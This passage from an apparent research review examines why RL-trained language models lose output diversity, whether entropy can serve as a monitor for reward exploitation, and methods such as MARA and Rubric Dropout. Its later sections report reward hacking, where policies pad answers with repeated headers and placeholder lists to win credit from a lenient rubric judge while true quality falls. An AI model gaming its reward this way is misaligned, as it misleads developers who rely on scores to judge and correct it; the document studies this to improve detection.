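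*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a possible cause, a feedback loop in a policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The push on an answer's score inside the policy equals the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. With A and B correct and C wrong, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. A's probability therefore grows relative to B's, which makes A's next push larger relative to B's. A KL penalty opposes this drift, but only weakly when β is small.

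Sinha, Elango and Liu call this a "rich get richer" dynamic in their slides on the same work, *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, and cancel it by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. On three tasks from the HypoSpace benchmark, scores rose from 16% to 44%, from 27% to 90%, and from 10% to 61%.

Outputs can narrow even when the reward carries no information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen and Llama models on school mathematics problems but decided each reward by a coin flip. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. Both algorithms clip their updates. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value when the batch was generated, the reward can't push it any further in that direction. The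 upper limit cuts off some increases and the lower limit cuts off some decreases. Random rewards should push each token up and down equally, but the tokens that hit the limits were rarer than average. Cutting off their increases lowers entropy, while cutting off their decreases raises it. At standard settings the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell. The runs had no KL penalty and no reward signal to exploit, so the fall was caused entirely by the optimizer.

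### What the correction does

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and the method takes the good answer that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The extra term exactly offsets the higher probability that the reference model gives z, so the best policy gives all good answers the same probability. This method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In the task with two valid numbers, the model learned in many MARA runs to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while still getting the format right.

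With a threshold of 0.95, A and B both count as good in the three-answer example, and A is the anchor. At β = 0.02, each gets just under 50% of the probability, and entropy is 0.70 nats instead of 0.06. Expected gold is 1.05 if the proxy is right about B and 0.75 if it is wrong, compared with 1.10 and 0.51 without the correction. The correction therefore reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss. If B is bad, the corrected policy is still worse than the reference model, at 0.75 against 0.83, even though its entropy looks healthy.

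They also tried the method on open-ended chat. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against one reward model and scored it on test prompts with a second reward model, which is a rough stand-in for a gold measure.

| Training | Trained-on reward | Second reward model | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answer types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
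| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| MARA, usual KL direction | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 4.1 |
| MARA, opposite KL direction | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 4.6 |

RLOO is another algorithm that compares answers within a group, and MARA ran on top of a similar one. Both ordinary methods lowered semantic diversity, while the second reward model's scores rose slightly. MARA reached nearly the same reward as RLOO on the model used for training and scored higher on the second model. This might be because MARA ignores fine distinctions among high-scoring answers, which a reward model can easily get wrong. This was one small experiment, and the second model's scores had standard errors of about 0.1. A developer watching only semantic diversity would have seen no difference between the RLOO run and the better of the MARA runs.

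### Accuracy that rises as entropy falls

The clearest large-scale evidence that outputs can narrow while a model really improves comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. They chose checkable tasks "to avoid reward hacking", and by default used no KL penalty. Policy entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling toward zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose and then leveled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

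A curve with two fitted constants described the relation between accuracy R and policy entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the curve gives an accuracy of 23% at an entropy of 1 nat, 34% at 0.5 nats and 40% at zero. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the maximum accuracy is always b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. A monitor that treated falling entropy as a sign of exploitation would have flagged all of these runs, most strongly during the steps when the models improved most.

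Their explanation for the fall is a covariance. In an idealized version of the training algorithm, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(y), A(y))

where η is the step size and A(y) is the advantage. Entropy falls when the answers that the policy already favors are also the ones that score well, and rises when rare answers score well. This is also why entropy rose at first in the example with an overrated rare answer. On easy problems, where the model's confidence was mostly deserved, the covariance was higher. A rapid early fall in entropy may therefore mean that the starting model already knew a lot.

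The fit does not show that the models had to lose entropy to become accurate. Both quantities change quickly at first and then settle, so a simple curve can link them even if neither causes the other. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, and it did not hold when they restricted updates on the tiny share of tokens with the highest covariance. After entropy had leveled off in the ordinary run, one version of this method kept it more than ten times as high. Average accuracy rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, the method acted on only 2 tokens in 10,000, so a few tokens can determine how average entropy changes.

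In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by holding entropy near its starting value throughout training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept improving and overtook that of an ordinary run. They also measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy, which was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, and 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. Even with a reliable reward, then, a model can improve with or without losing entropy.

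### Should an unreliable proxy leave the policy varied?

Extreme narrowing might show too much trust in the proxy, even if the proxy turns out to be right. In the three-answer example, the policy at β = 0.02 gives B 99% of the time because the proxy scores it 0.1 higher than A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a lead of 0.1 wins only 52.5% of comparisons, so labelers would split almost evenly between the two. A developer who knows that reward models make errors has little reason to favor B so heavily over such a small difference.

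GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, calling diversity "the rational response to uncertainty in the reward". They also point out that uncertainty alone is not enough to produce it. Suppose a developer thinks B is equally likely to be worth 1.1 or 0.5. B's expected gold is 0.8 and A's is 1.0, so the policy with the highest expected gold gives A every time. If the chance that B is worth 1.1 were above five in six, the best policy would give B every time. Its entropy is zero in both cases, so doubt about the proxy can change which answer is best without making varied answers better.

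Varied answers help when a policy gives several and only the best one counts. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore train the policy with an objective that draws several answers from it, draws one reward function from a range of plausible ones, and counts only the highest reward in the set. With two draws, and B's two possible rewards equally likely, a policy that gives B with probability q and A otherwise has an expected score of 1 + 0.1q − 0.3q². The score is highest when q is one in six, which gives an entropy of 0.45 nats. This assumes that someone can recognize the better of the two answers, as a user choosing between drafts might. A chatbot that sends only one reply still does best by giving A every time.

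In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on mathematics using scores from eight judges. Six, three or only one of the judges had the correct answer to compare with, and the model had no information about which judges were reliable. The set-based objective was more robust than ordinary training and than pessimistic methods that took the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. On unseen competition problems, it also produced at least one correct answer in several attempts more often. That metric directly rewards variety, so the result supports the method for users who can check several answers.

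A second argument for keeping outputs varied is that the KL penalty gives some protection against errors in the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that a policy trained with the penalty is also robust to an adversary who makes limited changes to the rewards. The policy is protected against a fall in an answer's reward of up to β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). For B, this limit is 0.067 at β = 0.1 and 0.024 at β = 0.02, so the narrower policy has less protection. But the proxy's error in the bad case is 0.6, and no value of β in this example raises the limit for B above 0.09, its lead over the reference model's average reward. Even a penalty strong enough to keep the policy varied therefore doesn't protect it against an error that large.

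The argument supports a weaker signal than the one we started with. As the policy concentrates on B, the difference in expected gold between the good and bad cases grows from 0.18 for the reference model to 0.35 at β = 0.1 and 0.59 at β = 0.02. The concentration doesn't show which case is real. Entropy is also a poor measure of this difference, because a policy that always gave A would have zero entropy and lose nothing if the proxy were wrong about B.

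Overconfidence may well be a fault in a model, but it also appears when the reward is sound. Jin and colleagues found that training on problems with checkable answers made their model assign higher probability to both its right and wrong answers, and shrank the difference between the two. Both effects were stronger in runs that lost more entropy.

A developer would have to examine the reward differences that made a policy narrow to find out whether it relies too heavily on the proxy. If reward models trained on separate sets of comparisons rank A and B differently, the evidence is far too weak to justify a policy that gives B 99% of the time. Agreement between the models would be reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out errors they share, such as a bias toward long answers because all the labelers preferred them.

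## Chat models that became less varied while their answers improved

A program checked the answers in the mathematics runs, so a faulty reward model could not explain the falling entropy. Chat models usually have no such check, so exploitation is a possible explanation whenever their outputs become less varied. Kirk and colleagues, who made the best-known measurements of this effect, found that the policies with less varied outputs mostly gave better answers.

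### One summary per post

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit users' own summaries and trained a reward model on the comparisons collected for OpenAI's summarizer. They then used the reward model for PPO training with a KL penalty and, separately, for best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model.

GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with reference summaries. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by the RLHF policy and then the fine-tuned model. The order was the same on news articles, although the training had used only Reddit posts. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so the RLHF policy was better than the fine-tuned model on both kinds of text but no more robust to the change. RLHF was more robust in a test of instruction-following models, where the unfamiliar requests contained several steps.

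Within a prompt, the RLHF policy's summaries were much less diverse than the fine-tuned model's, both in wording and by embedding similarity. Across prompts the difference was small. A contradiction classifier found no meaningful difference in either case. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, in five sizes. The smallest and largest had these diversity scores:

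| Measure | 125M, fine-tuned | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, fine-tuned | 6.7B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a prompt, n-grams | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Within a prompt, embeddings | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Across prompts, n-grams | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across prompts, embeddings | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The larger policy had come to write nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as before. They showed no sign of a template like the one built around "postponees". A monitor that measured only the variation among summaries of the same post would have shown a near-total collapse in diversity.

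The smallest policy is more suspicious because it also lost diversity across prompts. In a side experiment, a reward model of that size picked the preferred summary only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, so a rise in its score would not be evidence of better summaries. The 350-million-parameter reward model was also at chance (50%), but its policy lost almost no diversity across prompts. Results from two small models can't establish whether diversity across prompts is the better warning sign.

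Best-of-16 used the same LLaMA reward model as RLHF and won more comparisons. Its outputs across prompts were about as diverse as the fine-tuned model's, or more so. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the RLHF policy's loss of diversity across prompts. But best-of-16 is a mild form of optimization, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the distribution it samples from.

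They also varied the KL penalty from β = 0.01 to β = 1. Stronger penalties reduced diversity within a prompt and generally made the summaries worse, even though they should have preserved more of the starting model's variety. The objective can't explain this, so the optimizer is more likely the cause, as it was when the rewards were coin flips. This is a problem for treating lost diversity as a sign of reward exploitation, because the least varied policies were under the least pressure to raise the proxy reward.

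Most of the evidence that quality rose comes from GPT-4's verdicts, which matched labelers' choices on Reddit summaries about as often as labelers matched each other. In a small human check, two people judged the LLaMA models' outputs on 25 inputs from each dataset. On Reddit posts, the RLHF policy beat the reference in 48% of judgments and the fine-tuned model did so in 40%, a difference of four judgments out of 50. On news, both won 30%, although GPT-4's verdicts had put the RLHF policy at 24% and the fine-tuned model at 8%. The check is too small to overturn the main result, and OpenAI's labelers had already preferred summaries from moderately optimized policies, but the human evidence for an improvement on unfamiliar text is weak.

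With that reservation, this loss of diversity is the kind of false alarm we would expect from the earlier calculation. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity only in finished models, so we can't tell whether further training would have lowered quality, or whether diversity would have started to change differently before it did.

The researchers found no meaningful loss of diversity in the instruction-following models. They suspect that the diversity measures, designed for short texts, do not work well on long answers. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuned model had learned from outputs of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, so the comparison may have started from a model whose outputs already lacked variety.

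### Diversity lost before reward training

Supervised fine-tuning can greatly reduce variety, even though it has no reward model to exploit. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony and colleagues, measured the diversity of both next-token predictions and generated outputs after each stage of training in a controlled series of models. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. A single figure for diversity after training therefore combines several effects, and the stage where the loss appears may depend on whether diversity is measured by policy entropy or on whole answers.

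Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at each training stage of Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each one. The "Think" version reasons at length before answering, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. A third group skipped the first two stages. The table gives the embedding diversity of responses to the same prompt, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's.

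| Version | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think was fine-tuned on reasoning traces written by just two other models, and nearly all of its loss of diversity came from that stage. Instruct's developers started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained it on data from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase or reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports the same from other experiments. The direction depends on the model and the dataset, and some models start out more varied than the text they are meant to imitate.

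The losses in diversity came with large gains in quality. A judge model rated the stories by Think and Instruct better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models that skipped fine-tuning kept nearly all their diversity in story writing but performed worst. They won only about half of their comparisons with the base model and solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, against 93% for Think.

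Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. To separate out this part, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had been in wrong programs. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% remained, and on mathematics 57–64%. Less variety among correct answers is harmless to someone who wants one correct answer, but it is a disadvantage to someone who samples repeatedly. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks raised accuracy on a single try but lowered the chance that at least one of several tries was right. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this drop.

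Given these results, monitoring should compare a chat model with its reference model rather than its base model. A comparison with the base model can attribute to reward training a loss of diversity that fine-tuning caused. Even with the reference model as the baseline, an attractor may have come from the demonstrations if another model wrote them, as possibly happened with text-davinci-002.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

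Narrowing can also begin with the people whose choices the reward model learns. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor familiar, predictable text over equally good but less usual text. They call this typicality bias, and cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and judge easily read statements to be more truthful. Their model of the reward is

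r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π₀(y) is its probability under a base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When α = 0, equally useful answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Any positive α makes the more common answers even more common, as a lower sampling temperature would. Suppose the reference model's answers to a request for a coffee joke are split 60% to 40% between two equally good jokes. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5, and the first joke's share rises to 88%. The chance that two users get different jokes drops from 48% to 21%.

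To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how strongly the answers' probabilities under a base model predicted the difference in helpfulness. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

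So raters do tend to favor text to which a base model assigns high probability, at least in this dataset. It is harder to work out how much this narrows a model's output, because the estimate uses log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average, the estimate of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 in the formula for a 100-token answer. At β = 0.05, that gives an exponent of 1.11, whereas inserting 0.57 directly gives 12.4. The smaller exponent still matters because whole answers differ greatly in probability. If one answer's log-probability is 20 nats higher than another's, an exponent of 1.11 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 10. But the estimate doesn't show that typicality bias accounts for most of the observed loss of diversity.

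It is also unclear whether all of α is bias. Of two answers with equal correctness ratings, one can still be clearer or better organized, and clear writing is often more predictable.

### Faithful to the raters

Typicality bias is hard to classify as a sound or an exploited proxy, because the same policy can be judged differently depending on how we measure quality. Suppose the reward model predicts its raters perfectly. If the gold reward is more ratings from the same people, proxy and gold rise together as the policy tells the first coffee joke more often, and the narrowing counts as a false alarm. If the gold reward is r_true, the jokes are equally good, so gold stays flat while the proxy rises, which meets the definition of a widening proxy–gold gap. A person who asks for two different jokes would say the service had become worse.

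Zhang and colleagues present the bias as a cause of narrowing that would remain even if the reward model matched the raters' preferences perfectly. Whether the raters' taste is a flaw depends on what they were supposed to judge. A rater comparing two jokes sees each joke once and may reasonably choose the safer one. But when a model makes that same choice for millions of users, they all get the same joke, and the raters never saw or chose that outcome.

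More data should affect this kind of narrowing differently. In experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, more comparisons made a reward model harder to overoptimize because they reduced its errors. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that biases shared by the raters persist as the preference data grow. A developer could therefore train reward models on increasing numbers of comparisons from the same raters and optimize a policy equally far against each. If the narrowing shrinks as the data grow, that would suggest it came from errors in the reward model. If it persists, the raters, the starting model or the optimizer would be the more likely cause.

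### What a different prompt brings back

If the narrowed model can still produce answers as varied as before, the right prompt might elicit them. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses, with a probability for each, instead of one. They call this technique Verbalized Sampling, and they tested it on poem writing with Tulu 3, another open model with released checkpoints. The scores measure embedding diversity as a percentage.

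| Stage | One poem per request | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | not applicable |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | about 30% |
| After DPO | 10.8% | about 30% |

After DPO, the model retained 24% of the base model's diversity under ordinary requests and 67% under Verbalized Sampling. The same weights can look badly collapsed or moderately varied depending on the prompt, so a diversity alarm's readings are meaningful only if its prompts are held fixed. About 70% of the fall under ordinary requests came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used, so typicality bias in raters' preferences can't have caused that part.

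Asking for probabilities may add little to the diversity gained by asking for several answers at once. Averaged over several models, diversity in joke writing was 30% for single requests, 59% when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 63% with Verbalized Sampling. Human raters also saw only a slight difference between the last two. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. In both list formats, the model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate requests don't allow this, so part of the gain comes from changing the task rather than from a wider distribution over single answers.

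Karouzos and colleagues also tried stopping Think from reasoning before it answered, which lowered its accuracy on hard tasks and left its diversity as low as before. They conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone. The Verbalized Sampling results suggest that this conclusion is too broad, since asking for a list is quite different from removing the reasoning.

Recovering variety with a new prompt doesn't rule out reward exploitation, however, because a policy that exploits its reward model on ordinary requests might still produce a varied list when asked for one. It would be interesting to know whether the wedding policy could have listed five plots without a wedding.

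### Similar answers from different models

A model's outputs can also be less varied than what people have written. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, use "generative monoculture" for outputs that are much less diverse than the training data available for the task. For example, a model may write only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. Each review may be good by itself, but together they misrepresent what readers thought. The same tendency is useful in programming, because the models write efficient code more often.

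Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for loss of variety both within and across models. They drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases.

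Those numbers need a baseline for comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one request are similar even without convergence, because they share a topic and a format. They obtained most of the original responses and compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported between models. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% in *Artificial Hivemind*, even though that study used a sampling method meant to add variety. Some convergence therefore remains after accounting for the baseline.

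When asked for a metaphor involving time, 43 of the original models mentioned a river in 90% of their responses. People might also mention a river often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, but neither group has a human baseline to show whether 90% is excessive. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

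The convergence, if real, would not by itself show that the models are exploiting their reward models. If each company's reward model had its own accidental errors, we would expect each policy to settle on a different output, as OpenAI's summarizer did with "postponees". Agreement on the river suggests a shared cause. That cause could still be a flaw in the rewards, if the reward models learned from the same comparisons or from raters with the same taste. Typicality bias predicts this pattern, because base models trained on similar text would favor similar answers, and each round of preference training would further concentrate their output on those answers.

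But the models also share training sources unrelated to a reward. Olmo 3 Think learned from the outputs of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 Instruct learned from those of several GPT models, so either could have copied phrases that those models often use. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible explanations, but do not determine the cause.

Their ratings do reveal a weakness in reward models that training could magnify. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses, then compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well among responses of similar quality. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations tend to weaken when the responses hardly differ. Still, if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, a policy trained with a weak KL penalty will settle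 on one of them. This would narrow each model's outputs, but it would make different models alike only if their reward models made the same arbitrary distinctions.

A developer could test the shared-reward explanation by training copies of one reference model against reward models built from the ratings of separate groups of people. If every copy settles on the river metaphor, including those whose reward model scores other metaphors just as highly, the preference came from the reference model or the optimizer. If only the copies whose reward model scores the river highest settle on it, the preference came from the reward model.

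## Medical and science models trained on rubrics: entropy and quality measured together

To test whether diversity falls when a policy exploits its reward, researchers need a proxy score, a gold score and a diversity measure from the same training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for models that answer medical and science questions. The ordinary runs lost quality late in training and had lower policy entropy than the runs in which quality held up better.

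### A checklist as the reward

No program can check whether an explanation of a disease is a good one. For such tasks, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = Σ wₖ sₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prints part of a rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. It gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the ionization of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be given with the measurement temperature. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the first and third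 would score 14/23, or 0.61.

Yang and colleagues took their rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, which averages about 30 criteria per medical prompt and about 27 per science prompt. Many of the criteria concern form. The rubric for a question about rolling a die gives credit for at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. Another, for a question about an elbow injury in small children, gives credit for a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and for the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy can meet such criteria with little knowledge of the subject, and a habit like opening with a bulleted summary can earn credit on every prompt whose rubric rewards good organization.

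The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded every training answer, so its score is the proxy. Every 20 steps, the current policy also answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded those answers. Sonnet's score is the gold score, but Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for periodic checks but not for every training answer. The medical test had 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians, and the science test had 368 research questions that did not occur in training.

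Both judges apply the same rubric to the same answers, so the gold score can reveal criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly marks as met, but not faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues look for the gold score falling while the proxy score rises. They disregard the size of the gap between the two scores, since a judge that is merely stricter would always give lower scores.

### Gold falls while the proxy climbs

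When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts, both scores rose at first. Gold peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science prompts, gold peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in gold scores with learned reward models. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the science criteria and Sonnet accepted 46.0%. GPT-4o-mini almost never rejected a criterion that Sonnet accepted, so nearly all of its errors favored the policy.

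Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap with an older Qwen model, using a panel of three frontier models as the reference. This confirmation is only partly independent, because both teams include researchers at Scale AI and used RubricHub and GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B.

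Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the training data, the score of the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the better judge kept nearly all of its gain.

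Those paired runs differ only in how easy the judge is to exploit, so they would be ideal for testing a diversity alarm, but Mahmoud and colleagues report no diversity measure for them. Their analysis of the judges' errors gives some reason to expect that such an alarm would miss exploitation. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer had left out, and in 29% it accepted a related claim in place of the right one. These proportions hardly changed during training. A policy can benefit from this leniency while writing different text for every question, so it need not settle on a template.

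When exploitation starts also depends on the gold measure. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78% of medical prompts, even though the policy had been trained with the better judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something in the answer, and only 9% to avoiding errors or other undesirable content.

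*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found damage even earlier in training. It tested medical policies on criteria from physicians about whether an answer gets the important decision right, such as clearly telling someone to seek emergency care. Over three runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score on these criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, although coverage of ordinary rubrics ended higher than it began. If the policies in *Rubric Dropout* behaved similarly, exploitation began long before step 240, leaving very little time for an entropy alarm to go off first.

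### Repeated headers and low entropy

Late in training, the ordinary policies in *Rubric Dropout* wrote answers that consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but added little content. On science prompts, every late answer reached the length limit.

Yang and colleagues compared this policy with two others trained with some criteria left out at each step. Independent dropout removes criteria one by one, and block dropout removes similar criteria together. The table gives their science results for the 8-billion-parameter model, taking the independent run to be the one that dropped about half the criteria. "Overclaim" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepts and Sonnet rejects.

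| Training | Policy entropy, steps 300–600 | Gold, steps 400–600 | Overclaim, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.295 | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Independent dropout | 0.347 | 57.4% | 29.5% |
| Block dropout | 0.356 | 58.9% | 27.8% |

The run with the lowest entropy had the lowest gold score and the most overclaiming. The medical runs ranked in the same order, with smaller differences in both entropy and gold score. The full-rubric runs therefore show a widening proxy–gold gap, a visible template and comparatively low entropy in the same policy. The evidence for OpenAI's summarizer and the wedding stories is less complete.

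But the entropy figures may reflect repetition within each answer rather than similarity between answers. A model that repeats its own headers produces many tokens with near certainty, which lowers the average. Suppose ordinary prose has an entropy of 0.35 nats per token and repeated text has 0.05. If repeated text makes up a fifth of the output, the average falls to 0.29, even if the prose is as varied as before. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a difference in output diversity, but they did not publish distinct-n, embedding similarity or any other comparison of several answers. The template is better evidence that answers had become alike, but they describe it without counting how often it occurs.

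### Why dropping criteria might weaken a template

At each training step, Rubric Dropout randomly removes a fraction f of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to the prompt on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable, and makes a new selection at the next step. Tests always use the full rubric.

When criteria are randomly removed from the rubric, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns its reward only some of the time. Suppose one answer beats the others in its group on a single criterion worth 10 points, while another beats them on ten criteria worth 1 point each. Each leads by 10 points under the full rubric, and by 5 on average if every criterion has a 50% chance of remaining. The first answer's lead is then either 10 or 0, a standard deviation of 5, while the second's usually stays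 near 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

A template with headers, numbered lists and a summary may satisfy many criteria at once. If so, it resembles the second answer, and dropout does little against it. Block dropout partly addresses this by removing similar criteria together. If three criteria restate one requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while block dropout at the same rate removes them half the time. Yang and colleagues grouped the criteria into blocks before training by comparing their sentence embeddings. In all six combinations of subject and model size, their chosen block run had a higher late gold score than the independent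 run, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### What the averages can't show

The entropy averages begin at step 300, after gold had peaked near step 200 in science and step 240 in medicine, so they can't show whether entropy gave any advance warning. Yang and colleagues averaged over this period because entropy at single steps was noisy. Neither the paper nor its appendices plot entropy over time or give a starting value, so it is unclear how much entropy the full-rubric policy lost or whether most of the loss came before the peak.

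The comparison also relies on very few runs. Only the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts had repeated dropout runs. With independent dropout, its late gold score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% in the full-rubric run, so only one of the two showed a gain. The 2-point gain for the larger medical model could easily be chance. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be chance, but it too comes from one dropout run and one full-rubric run.

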